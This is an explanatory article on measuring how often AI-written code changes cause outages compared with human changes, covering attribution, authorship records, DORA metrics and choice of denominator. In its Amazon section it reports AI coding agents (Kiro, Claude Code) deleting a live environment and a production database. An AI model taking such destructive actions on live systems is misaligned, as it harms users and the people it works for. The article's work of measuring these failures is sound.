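# Outage rates of autonomous AI code changes compared with human engineering teams: what a fair comparison would measure

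## How do code changes cause outages, and what do teams already count?

The outage rate of a group of software changes is the number of outages they cause divided by a measure of how much work they contain. A change is one reviewed unit of modified code or configuration, which programmers call a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub and a diff at Meta. An outage is an event in which users lose a service or an essential function of it. Companies have long used failure rates to judge how well they release software. Now that AI systems write much of that software, companies can also use these rates to compare how often AI-written and human-written changes cause outages.

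Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stated in its share prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Montoro, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, 2026). Anthropic did not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code reaches production (the live systems that users rely on) without a person editing it. More changes can cause more outages even if AI code is no worse than human code. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. If headcount and the outage rate per change stayed the same, the 51% rise would increase the number of outages by the same percentage.

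### How many outages come from changes

Services also fail because hardware breaks, a supplier goes down or traffic surges, so some outages have nothing to do with who wrote the code. One estimate, from the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering (the practice of having software engineers run large services), is that changes to a live system account for roughly 70% of outages. Google's engineers use "change" broadly, and their examples of what breaks a service include a new configuration, a feature launch and even a new type of user traffic.

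A more recent figure is close to it. In Slack's *Deploy Safety*, an account of a reliability programme that began in mid-2023, the messaging company traced 73% of its customer-facing incidents to changes it had made itself, code releases above all. (An incident is any unplanned event in production that needs a response, so the category is wider than outages.)

Other counts are much lower. *Why stopping deployments doesn't stop incidents* (Smith, 2023) cites records from three large organisations in which surprise events triggered most incidents and planned changes triggered a minority. An undated blog post, *Incidents*, attributes about a third of customer impact to changes, and half of that third to software releases. The blog post weights incidents by customer impact, while Slack counts each incident once, so the two figures could differ even for the same company. Slack's figure is probably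 the best to use because it has a date and a clear numerator, but it covers only one company at a time when agents wrote very little code.

Even if the high estimates are right, a company's total number of outages is a limited measure of its programmers' work. If changes cause 70 of every 100 outages and AI doubles those 70, the total rises to 170. Better hardware over the same period could hide a good deal of that increase.

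A fair comparison should count configuration changes as well as code changes. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026), a study of the foundation behind Wikipedia, found that changes made in response to incidents were 4.6 times more likely than other changes to target server configuration. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the repairs rather than the original faults, but a study that looked only at program code would probably miss an important source of failure.

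### The path of a change to production

At Meta, engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Each author describes the change and a plan for testing it, then asks colleagues for review. The author revises the change until the reviewers accept it, and it then "lands", meaning it joins the shared codebase. Each change goes through automated tests and a gradual release before it reaches most users.

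Faults are introduced when code is written, and some are much easier to notice than others. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look after running services, includes a catalogue of them. In one, new code reads database rows by column name while an older component still returns the values by position, so every query fails. In another, a setting leaves two programs set to different network ports. The catalogue also includes latent defects, which have no effect until someone switches on the feature that contains them.

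A code reviewer can catch mistaken logic, a security hole, or code that runs but does the wrong thing. Reviewers are less good at foreseeing how a change will interact with systems outside the code they are reading. Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective test in which this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would be a real gain, though most would still have got through.

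Meta also runs a model, the Diff Risk Score, that predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) report in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* that holding back the riskiest tenth of changes captures over 40% of outages. The rest come from changes the model rated as less risky.

Google's *Testing for Reliability* separates traditional tests, which check software offline during development, from production tests, which check a live service. An automated offline test that ran a real query would catch the column-name fault immediately, but not a fault that depends on live traffic or on a setting that exists only in production.

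*RippleGUItester* (2026), a paper on testing graphical software, reports that 11,910 of 97,347 changes merged into the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025 (12.2%) introduced new bugs that review and offline tests had missed. This is an underestimate, because some bugs are never found and others are never linked to the change that introduced them.

In a **gradual release**, engineers first send the new version to a small part of the system, the "canary", and watch it before going further. This catches faults that appear quickly under real use. Slack aims to detect a bad release before it reaches 10% of its machines. A canary offers little protection against a slow memory leak or a latent defect, and none if the change bypasses the gradual release. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, used to send certain configuration changes across its whole network instantly.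 After a series of incidents, it began releasing them in steps with health checks, as it already did with software.

Once a fault is live, teams can still limit the damage by detecting it and restoring the earlier version. Slack's customers reported that interruptions became more disruptive after about ten minutes, so the company aimed to detect and fix faults within ten minutes when the process was automatic and twenty when it was manual. It introduced automatic rollbacks in April 2024. By January 2025, the hours of customer impact from its more serious change-triggered incidents had fallen 90% from their peak. However, restoring old code does not restore data that the new code deleted.

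Slack reduced the harm from bad releases mainly by catching and reversing them faster, and its account does not rely on programmers making fewer mistakes. Equally good code will therefore produce different outage figures under different release systems. If a firm automatically rolls back bad releases from its agents but not from its human teams, the agents will look safer than they are.

Some companies take a cruder approach and stop all releases at critical times. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) describes freezes at Amazon Prime Video that block every change regardless of risk. Meta used to do the same during the holiday season but now bases release decisions on risk scores.

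### The ladder of outcomes

A faulty change can leave a trace at several points, and teams record some of these far more readily than others.

| Outcome | What a team counts | How it can differ from an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Build failure | Changes that cannot be turned into a working program | Nothing has reached users |
| Revert | Later changes that undo an earlier one | The reason may be a postponed launch or a change of mind |
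| Follow-up fix | Later changes that correct a fault in an earlier one | The fault may be trivial, or nobody may have met it |
| Incident | Unplanned production events that need a response | Users may notice nothing |
| Outage | Incidents in which users lose a service or an essential function | |

Counts of outages, reverts and follow-up fixes overlap. One outage may lead to a revert within minutes and a follow-up fix the next day, so a study that added all three counts together would count the same fault three times.

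It is tempting to treat a lower rung as a stand-in for a higher one, since reverts are plentiful and outages rare. The trouble is that several separate probabilities lie between a fault and an outage:

outage rate per change = (share of changes with a fault) × (share of those whose fault escapes every check) × (share of those that live conditions trigger) × (share of those that cost users the service before someone intervenes)

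For simplicity, this assumes each faulty change has one fault. A revert rate mostly reflects the first two terms, but it also includes reverts unrelated to faults. It gives the outage rate only if the later terms are the same for both groups, which usually nobody has checked.

Meta's own data show that revert rates can be a poor guide to production incident rates. The company runs a system called RADAR that automatically reviews code changes and lands the ones it rates as low-risk. Adams and colleagues found that changes reviewed by RADAR had a third of the revert rate of other changes, but a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Estimating the difference in incidents from reverts alone would have understated it by a factor of about 17. A likely reason is that RADAR accepts work such as deleting unused code, where a mistake gets reverted but seldom breaks anything users depend on. Neither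 ratio compares AI with human authors, because RADAR handles changes by both people and machines and selects for safety.

Revert counts can also understate outages, since a group of changes might have few reverts and many outages if its faults are rare but are in critical systems.

Absolute rates differ even more than ratios. In Firefox, 12.2% of changes had bugs, while Liu and colleagues put the share of Meta's changes that cause an outage at about two in a thousand, some sixty times lower. This gap is almost no evidence of whose engineers are more careful, because the Firefox figure counts bugs of every size, while the Meta figure counts only events that the company's incident process recorded and investigators could trace to one particular change. Meta calls these events outages, although some may be closer to incidents in the sense used here.

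### DORA's measures

Many teams already track a standard set of figures from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that published its first study in 2014 and now belongs to Google. Its unit is the deployment, the release of one or more changes to production. Three of its five current measures concern failure, and Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines them in words that amount to these formulas:

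- Change failure rate (DORA now writes "change fail rate") = deployments that require immediate intervention ÷ all deployments
- Deployment rework rate = unplanned deployments made as a result of a production incident ÷ all deployments
- Failed deployment recovery time = time from a failed deployment to recovery, which a team would normally average over its failures

Suppose a team made 200 deployments in a month, and eight needed an immediate rollback or an urgent fix. Its change failure rate is 8 ÷ 200, or 4%. If 12 of the 200 were unplanned releases in response to incidents, its rework rate is 6%. If the eight recoveries took 240 minutes in total, its average recovery time is 30 minutes.

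Suppose users lost the service in two of the eight failures, and each deployment contained four changes. The outage rate is then 1% of deployments, or 0.25% of changes. All four percentages describe the same month, and a journalist could report any of them as the team's "failure rate".

DORA has also changed its definitions. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, explains that until 2023 the recovery measure mixed failures caused by software changes with outside events such as a data centre outage. DORA then restricted it to failures caused by software changes, so recovery times from before and after that year do not measure the same thing. DORA added the rework rate in 2024. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), an industry analyst's account, notes that one would usually expect more unplanned deployments than failed ones, as in the example above. DORA's wording still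 varies slightly. One definition ties rework to an incident and the other to fixing bugs, so a team that repairs many small bugs would score worse on the second.

The change failure rate has two weaknesses as a measure of AI code. It counts deployments that cause problems needing immediate action, so a defect that surfaces three months later will probably not count against the release that introduced it. It also does not record whether a person or an AI wrote the change. DORA's surveys have linked greater use of AI with less stable delivery, but they do not identify which changes failed or who wrote them. Harvey also advises teams to apply the measures to one service at a time, because comparing a mobile app with a mainframe, for example, can mislead.

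### Three degrees of AI involvement

"AI-written code" covers at least three kinds of change. In an **AI-assisted change**, a person writes the code with help from an AI tool, for example by accepting suggested lines or pasting in a generated function. In an **agent-authored change**, an AI agent carries out the task itself, regardless of who reviews the result. An **autonomous change** is an agent-authored change that reaches production without a human approving it individually.

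Meta has examples of the last two. Its coding agent, RACER, was landing about 3,000 changes a week when Adams and colleagues wrote, 59% of them without human revisions. In RACER's ordinary mode, a developer still reads and accepts each change, even if it needs no revisions. Certain types of RACER task can produce autonomous changes, which land through RADAR with no human review after a delay in which a person may still object. To qualify, a task type must have caused no production incidents for 60 days and meet other conditions, such as a low revert rate.

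Most published data concern the first two arrangements. Even RADAR's 331,720 landed changes include human-written changes and mechanical edits by conventional tools as well as autonomous changes, and Meta gives no separate incident rate for the autonomous ones. Anthropic's 90% figure cannot be broken down either.

When people approve an agent's changes, the outage rate reflects both the agent and its reviewers, so a careful reviewer can make a mediocre agent look good. Without human review, the same agent may have a different rate, depending on how many of its faults the automated checks catch.

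## When is an outage caused by an AI-authored change?

An outage counts against AI-authored code only if an AI wrote the change that caused it. Incident reviews identify the change but often don't say whether an AI wrote it. Companies usually keep that information separately, in the logs of their coding tools. Calculating an outage rate therefore requires matching the two records, and a mistake in either can make AI look safer or more dangerous than it is.

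### Tracing an outage to a change

Engineers normally write a review after a serious incident. To find the cause, they first look at the changes that reached production shortly before the trouble began. They can undo one of these changes and see whether the service recovers. If there are too many to undo one by one, they can test a version from the middle of the list, work out which half contains the faulty change, and repeat, which programmers call bisecting. Finding one change among a thousand takes about ten tests. Bisecting only works if engineers can reproduce the fault, which is hard when it depends on live traffic.

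At Amazon Prime Video these reviews, known as Correction of Error reports, are mandatory, and engineers use them to link an incident to the commits responsible. (A commit is a saved set of edits, and one reviewed change can contain several.) Kurup's team turned the reports into a dataset in four steps:

1. The researchers started with 377 reports of change-induced incidents.
2. Teams formatted their reports inconsistently, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to extract the code reviews that engineers had named as root causes.
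3. Specialists checked every link from 2024 by hand.
4. The researchers ranked Prime Video's software packages by how many of these code reviews each had and kept the top 40. This left 100 code reviews, from which they labelled 149 commits as risky.

The manual check confirmed that each commit was the one the original engineers had blamed, so it would not have caught cases where they blamed the wrong one.

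The researchers deliberately dropped most packages, so the fall from 377 reports to 100 code reviews does not measure how often linking fails. They preferred a small set of reliable labels to a large set of doubtful ones. That is sensible for training a model to predict risk, but it would be a problem for measuring an outage rate, because every outage without a link drops out of the count.

If investigators miss the same share of links between changes and outages for both groups, both measured outage rates fall but their ratio stays the same. The shares might differ, though, because an engineer may recognise the symptoms of a change they wrote last week, while nobody may remember what an agent changed overnight. Suppose investigators can trace 90% of the outages caused by human changes back to those changes, but only 60% of those caused by AI changes. If the true rates were equal, the AI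 rate would appear to be a third lower.

Kurup's team found that about 5% of commits to production lead to an incident with a report of this kind, and noted that not every faulty change gets a report. That rate is 25 times Meta's 0.2%, but the two companies have different rules about which events to record, and neither figure separates AI-written changes from human-written ones.

For some outages, Liu and colleagues at Meta had experts mark which lines in the change were at fault. This takes more work than identifying only the change, but it helps a great deal when a person and an AI wrote different parts of the change.

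Some outages are caused by a combination of changes. One engineer might rename a setting on the same afternoon that another writes code relying on the old name. Each change would work alone, but the service fails when both are live. Researchers could count the outage against the later change, count it against both, or assign half an outage to each. Any of these rules is defensible if the researchers choose it before they know who wrote which change.

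### Finding out who wrote the change

The best evidence of authorship is a record that the coding tool makes during writing. The tool can log which characters a model produced, which ones a person typed, and whether the person accepted the model's text unaltered. Google has studied provenance (the record of who or what wrote each part of a change) down to individual bytes. The weakness of this method is that the record can be incomplete. If an engineer copies a function from a chatbot in a web browser, the editor may record only that text was pasted. Later edits, such as moving the code into another file, can also break the link between the code and its record.

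Commit labels are an easier way to identify AI-authored changes. Some coding agents add a line to the commit message naming themselves as co-author, and others submit work from their own accounts. Anyone can read these labels in a public project, which makes them useful for research on open-source software. But a developer can delete the label or switch it off, and tools that only suggest the next few lines typically leave none. A label also applies to the whole commit, so it looks the same whether the agent wrote everything or made a small correction. Missing labels are probably much more common than false ones, so the commits classified as human-written will include some AI code.

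For old code without records, researchers may have no alternative but to guess from the code itself whether an AI wrote it, using a trained classifier or an experienced reader. These guesses are weak evidence because a three-line fix has hardly any style, automatic formatters remove much of what style there is, and a detector trained on one generation of models may fail on the next.

Errors in detecting which changes an AI wrote tend to make real differences in outage rates look smaller. Suppose an AI wrote 3,000 of a company's 10,000 changes, and AI changes cause 4 outages per thousand while human changes cause 2. A detector that recognises 80% of the AI changes and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones would put 2,400 AI changes and 700 human changes in its "AI" group. That group would have about 11 outages in 3,100 changes, or 3.5 per thousand. The "human" group would have about 15 in 6,900,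 or 2.2 per thousand. The company would measure a ratio of 1.6 when the true ratio is 2.

Checking authorship more carefully after an outage can also make AI code look riskier than human code when the two are equally safe. Investigators look closely at the change that caused an outage and may ask its author whether an AI helped, but nobody asks this about changes that caused no trouble. Suppose an AI wrote half of 10,000 changes, and each half caused ten outages, or 2 per thousand changes. Only 3,000 of the 5,000 AI changes are labeled as AI-written, but investigators correctly identify all ten AI outages. The company then calculates an outage rate of 3.3 per thousand for AI (10 of 3,000) and 1.4 for humans (10 of 7,000). The AI rate appears to be 2.3 times the human rate, although the true rates are equal. To avoid this, a study should take authorship from the same record for every change,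 and that record should predate the outage.

Even a perfect record doesn't settle how to classify changes written by both AI and people. People revise about two in five of the changes that Meta's RACER lands, for example. Suppose an agent writes 90 lines of a change, an engineer rewrites another ten, and one of the engineer's lines causes an outage. The change counts as AI-authored if the test is any AI involvement or who wrote most of the lines, but as human-authored if the test is who wrote the lines at fault.

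Attributing an outage to whoever wrote the faulty lines comes closest to identifying the cause, and expert labels like Meta's make this rule usable. But some faults consist of a missing line, such as a check that nobody wrote. In other cases, the code is fine and the request was wrong. If a person tells an agent to delete a database table that is still in use, the agent may write correct code that causes an outage. When a manager makes the same mistake, the programmer's code still counts as the programmer's. The simplest consistent approach is to record who wrote the code, regardless of whose idea it was, and to report heavily mixed changes separately. This keeps the AI and human groups distinct, but makes both smaller.

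### Amazon's incidents in December 2025 and March 2026

The best-known cases don't fit these categories well. The Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes (summarised in Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated an environment (the set of running components a service needs). Amazon has since called the outage a "user error".

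If this account is right, an AI agent's action caused the outage, and there was no faulty code for a reviewer to find. Amazon's description of the cause as "user error" may also be right, because engineers decided how much access to give Kiro. An outage can depend both on a person granting too much access and on an agent misusing it, and "user error" covers only the first.

Alexey Grigorev, the engineer whose database gives Nolan's article its title, had a similar experience on a much smaller scale while updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete, and it erased a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon support. He later wrote that he had removed the safety checks by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

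An agent's mistaken deletion can be either a change or an action, depending on how the agent makes it, even though users lose the same service. Cloud engineers often describe an environment in a configuration file, and a tool then creates or deletes components to match. The deletion starts out as a change if the agent edits that file and a colleague approves the edit, but it is an action if the agent runs the delete command itself.

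The March 2026 case is more contested. Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and product prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document Amazon prepared for a meeting about the problem. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed that reference before the meeting.

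Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that "none of the incidents involved AI-written code". It said that in the one incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also described the meeting as a routine weekly review.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. An engineer who follows an agent's advice but types the code has arguably made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. The document also described a pattern over several months, while Amazon's denial, as reported, concerned the recent incidents. Amazon could settle the matter by publishing a list of the incidents that shows who or what wrote each change. Without that list, the deleted phrase is evidence that somebody at Amazon once saw a link, but it doesn't show how many incidents there were or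 how often they happened.

Amazon's explanation also seems to have changed within a week. The company first said that the chain of events began with an agent's bad advice. In the later statement that Nolan quotes, it said that "the cause was unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Both accounts can be true, since the first is about how the mistake arose and the second is about why it did so much damage. But an analyst who had read only the second would record no AI involvement.

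Accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the site. News reports described new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, but Amazon told Fortune it had introduced none.

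Requiring extra approval for AI-assisted changes should make them safer, so outage rates from before and after the rule would describe different processes. The rule would also give engineers a reason to leave the AI label off a change. If they did so mostly for small, harmless changes, the changes that kept the label would be riskier than AI-assisted changes as a whole, which would make AI look worse.

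### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, failed for users around the world. Microsoft's engineers traced the failure to an update they had made in July to the gateway servers that handle its network traffic. The update contained a latent defect that made processes on a busy server compete for the same lock until the server ran out of processing power and memory (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, so the update passed.

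It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, long enough to escape any study that followed each change for only 90 days. In Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, the company identified three conditions that together triggered the defect:

- planned maintenance had reduced the available capacity
- Teams traffic had shifted to the gateways used by Exchange Online, the company's email service
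- North American traffic was at its peak

When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

Microsoft blames the July update because these conditions, even in combination, are normally within its operating limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. This is a good way to choose a cause. The outage needed both the traffic and the defect, but a service should be able to handle a busy morning. The repair also supports blaming the defect. Engineers could not simply roll back a change that old, so they spent about 15 hours developing and deploying a patch that restored the earlier code path, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Service returned gradually as they applied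 it. Falling traffic may also have helped, so the recovery is strong evidence but not a controlled test.

Microsoft's explanation changed several times in eight days. On 13 November it blamed an earlier "network capacity upgrade" whose effects had surfaced after a recent network change. That may be a loose description of the July update, but nobody could have found the right commit from it. The preliminary report of 15 November attributed the missing capacity, almost 14% of the total, to an unrelated issue from the day before, while the final report refers to planned maintenance. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that an executive's summary also listed "three main factors", including the defect. Researchers building outage datasets should therefore wait for the final report.

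Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes Microsoft's statement of 13 November that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Taken literally, this rules out AI authorship of the July update. But Microsoft issued the statement two days before it reported the July defect to customers, and it is unclear whether anyone had checked by then who wrote that code. The company may have meant only that no AI agent had been acting out of control on its network. The headline of a German news item from the following week, *Laut Microsoft hat der verstärkte Einsatz von KI nichts mit dem jüngsten* (2026), reports a wider denial by Microsoft that its increased use of AI had anything to do with the failure. The case can reasonably be recorded as "no AI, according to the company", but a provenance record for the July update would be better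 evidence than either statement.

Days later, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, as did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked these outages to botched patches. AI models had been finding security flaws faster, and staff were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had given Congress the same explanation.

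The scale of this work makes the explanation plausible. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams do not always have time to test every update fully. But these general remarks and second-hand accounts do not identify the faulty patches the way Microsoft identified its July update.

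It is also unclear who wrote the patches. The large workforce suggests that people did much of the patching, though they may have used AI tools to write the code. Forlini raises the possibility that an AI recommended changes in bulk and people approved them without proper checks. If so, the AI did much more than find the flaws. For now, the public evidence supports only the claims that AI increased the number of urgent patches and that some of those patches went wrong.

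### A narrow, a middle and a broad definition

Three definitions cover these cases, each including everything in the one before:

- Under the narrow definition, an AI wrote the code or configuration that contained the fault.
- The middle definition adds outages that an AI brought about directly by other means, either by acting on a live system or by giving specific advice that a person carried out.
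- The broad definition adds outages for which AI helped create the circumstances, for example by finding flaws that people then rushed to patch.

A near miss does not count as an outage under any of them. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's database. The code never reached production, so it belongs in a study of code review.

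| Case | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | No, an agent's action | Yes, if the press account is right | Yes, if the press account is right |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 (the one incident in which Amazon acknowledged AI involvement) | No, according to Amazon | Yes, through advice | Yes |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026 | No, according to Microsoft | No, according to Microsoft | No, according to Microsoft |
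| Banks and the NSA, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if the account from Warner's office is right |

From the same four rows, a journalist could accurately write that nobody has publicly traced any of these outages to AI-written code, or that AI reportedly played a part in three cases out of four. Both headlines would mislead on their own. (The rows are also famous cases and not a sample, so they cannot give a rate under any definition.)

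The narrow definition is right for asking whether AI writes worse code than people do. Each outage that meets it should also have a tag showing whether the change was AI-assisted, agent-authored or autonomous. But if the narrow definition is used alone, small differences in working practice can exclude an outage from the count. If the Amazon engineer had asked the agent to make the edit instead of asking it for advice, the same wrong information could have caused an outage that counted.

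The middle definition closes that gap and suits a company deciding how much access to give its agents. It requires reviewers to judge how much an agent's advice contributed to an outage. An agent that recommends a specific wrong command has contributed much more than one that gives a vague overview, but two reviewers could disagree about cases in between, so they should classify cases separately and report how often they agreed.

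The broad definition is useful for asking how the spread of AI affects reliability as a whole. But where AI takes part in nearly all software work, nearly every outage will qualify. The definition also counts harm but not benefit. Some of the hurried patches may have prevented break-ins that would have caused longer outages, and incident logs don't record outages that never happened.

With a single compromise definition, readers couldn't tell which of these questions the figure answers, although it would be easier to report. Publishing all three figures takes little more work than publishing one if they come from the same list of outages, and that list should allow "unknown" as an entry so that the figures can be given as ranges. For example, a company with 20 outages, of which two met the narrow definition and three had unknown authorship, would report between two and five under that definition.

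Human outages need the same three counts. If an engineer deletes the wrong database by hand or follows a colleague's bad advice, the resulting outage belongs in the human middle count. An outage caused by a rushed patch for a flaw that a human researcher discovered belongs in the human broad count. A company that compared the broad AI count with the narrow human count would make AI look worse simply because it counted more kinds of involvement for AI than for humans.

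The definitions also differ in their denominators. The narrow count can be divided by the number of changes. To turn the middle count into a rate, a company would also need to know how many actions agents and people take on live systems and how often engineers act on advice, which few companies are likely to record. The broad count has no obvious denominator, so it may be best to publish it as a plain number of outages.

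## What should the number of outages be divided by?

After deciding which outages to count against AI-written code, a company has to choose the exposure, meaning the quantity it divides them by. The usual choice is the number of changes, but lines of code, deployments, completed features and months of service are also reasonable. The choice can reverse whether AI or human teams have the higher outage rate.

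Suppose people and AI agents work on the same service for a month. The people ship 1,000 changes, which average 50 lines each, complete 50 features in total and cause 5 outages. The agents also ship 1,000 changes, but theirs average 150 lines each, complete 150 features in total and cause 10 outages.

| Exposure | People's outages | Agents' outages | Agents' rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
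| Changes | 5 per 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 | Twice as high |
| Months of service | 5 per month | 10 per month | Twice as high |
| Lines | 1 per 10,000 | 0.67 per 10,000 | A third lower |
| Completed features | 10 per 100 | 6.7 per 100 | A third lower |

Every figure in the table is correct. The agents did three times as much work as the human teams and caused twice as many outages, so their outage rate is higher if the denominator ignores the extra work and lower if it includes it.

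Changing the denominator is most likely to reverse the ranking where the two groups' changes differ a lot in size. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median C++ change at Google has 89 lines when AI-generated and 33 when written by a person. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports almost no gap on GitHub, with medians of 90 lines for about 31,000 pull requests by agents and 88 for about 6,000 by people. But the median number of commits per pull request was one for agents and two for people, so if both groups caused equally many outages per pull request, the agents would look roughly twice as bad per commit.

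### What each rate is useful for

The outage rate per change helps a company decide how much checking a change needs before release, for example whether an agent's work can go out without a human reviewer. The company makes that decision for each change, so the change is the natural unit.

Anyone can lower this rate by splitting changes into smaller ones. If the agents in the example submitted each 150-line change as three 50-line changes, they would ship 3,000 changes. With the same code and the same 10 outages, their rate would drop from 10 per thousand to 3.3, a third below the people's rate. A new default setting in the coding tool would be enough to cause this, even if nobody meant to lower the rate. The size of people's changes also varies over time. At Meta, the number of significant lines in the average human-landed change more than doubled in a year, according to Adams and colleagues,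 so even the human rate per change may not be comparable from one year to the next.

The rate per line helps answer a narrower question of whether one author's code is more fault-prone than the same amount of another's. A team could use it to choose between two models that do similar work. But wordy code lowers this rate. If the agents wrote twice as many lines to build the same features and caused the same number of outages, their rate per line would halve. Reformatted files and code generated by non-AI tools also inflate the line count, so a company should exclude them.

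Dividing by size can also make bigger changes look safer. If outages increase more slowly than lines of code, whoever writes bigger changes gets a lower rate per line without being any more careful. Malaiya (2020), in the lecture slides *Module Size & Defect Density*, describes a stronger version of this argument from 1997, in which Rosenberg argued that larger modules would have fewer defects per line even if the number of defects had nothing to do with module size. Malaiya calls the argument flawed because it assumes that a huge module has no more defects in total than a tiny one. That assumption is too strong, but the problem with outages per line doesn't depend on it.

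The outage rate per deployment helps the people who run releases decide how often to release and how much to put in each release, but it depends heavily on how changes are bundled. Suppose people and agents each make 1,000 changes. People release theirs four at a time, in 250 deployments, and cause 5 outages. Agents release theirs one at a time, in 1,000 deployments, and cause 10. If each outage comes from a different deployment, 2% of the people's deployments fail and 1% of the agents' do, even though each agent change is twice as likely to cause an outage.

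Outages per completed feature is the most useful rate for deciding whether agents or people should build the next feature. Splitting changes or padding the code doesn't affect it. But features are hard to count. A new button and a new payment system could each count as one feature, and a team can call a feature complete while it still needs several fixes.

The rate also depends on how much other work each group does. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, 42.8% of the agents' pull requests were for features, compared with 28.5% of the human ones, while people did more build work and routine chores. If both groups caused equally many outages per pull request, dividing all outages by feature pull requests alone would make the agents' outage rate look a third lower. It is better to count only the outages that came from feature work, or to count maintenance tasks separately.

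The rate per month of service matters most to users, who don't care how many changes a company made. It also helps a company decide how many engineers to have on call and whether it is within its error budget, the amount of unavailability a service may have in a period before the company slows or stops releases. But it is a poor way to compare authors, because a team can lower it by doing less work.

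Time also affects the other rates, because a change that went live yesterday has had only one day to fail. If a company's agents ship more changes every month, their changes will be newer on average than the human ones, and the agents' outage rate will look lower than it is. The company can correct for this by following every change for the same length of time, such as 90 days, though it will miss defects that surface later.

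### More changes can mean more outages at a lower rate

For a given group of changes, the number of outages is a simple product:

outages per month = changes per month × outages per change

Suppose the agents in the example improve until they cause 4 outages per thousand changes, compared with the people's 5, so the company has them ship 3,000 changes a month instead of 1,000. They now cause 12 outages a month, up from 10. The company could truthfully say that its agents cause fewer outages per change than its engineers, even as its customers notice the service getting less reliable.

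If the number of changes doubles, the outage rate per change has to halve to keep the number of outages constant. With Meta's 51% growth in the number of changes, the rate has to fall by about a third.

The outage rate per change may depend on the number of changes, which this calculation doesn't account for. As Meta's volume of changes grew, the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. If reviewers respond to a backlog by reading less carefully, the outage rate will rise with the volume.

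Extra outages can still be worth accepting if the extra work is valuable. At the human engineers' rate of one outage per ten features, building 150 features would have caused 15 outages, whereas the agents caused 10. If the company needed only 50 features, the agents could have built them with about three outages. The worst case is when agents ship many changes that nobody needs, because users get more outages and nothing in return.

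### How the risk of failure grows with size

The evidence suggests that larger changes are riskier, but that risk grows more slowly than size. Dividing outages by lines changed would be fair if a 150-line change were three times as risky as a 50-line one, and dividing by the number of changes would be fair if the two were equally risky.

The clearest figures come from an old study of the software for a Lucent telephone switch. Purushothaman and Perry, in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, examined 72,258 records, each covering the edits to one file for one maintenance request. They treated an edit as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines. By that test, fewer than 4% of one-line edits introduced an error, compared with nearly 50% of edits of more than 500 lines. Edits over 500 times as large were thus only roughly 12 times as likely to introduce an error.

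Some flattening is inevitable because a probability can't go above 100%, but that limit doesn't explain the result. If each line had an independent 4% chance of containing an error, a 500-line edit would almost certainly contain at least one, yet about half of the large edits had none that anyone later fixed. The study counted defects in one system that people wrote decades ago, so the exact figures probably don't apply to outages from modern code.

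*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a much larger recent study, found a weaker link. It examined 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects and checked whether later bug fixes involved the same files. The risk was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones. This is some evidence against the common advice that smaller changes are always safer.

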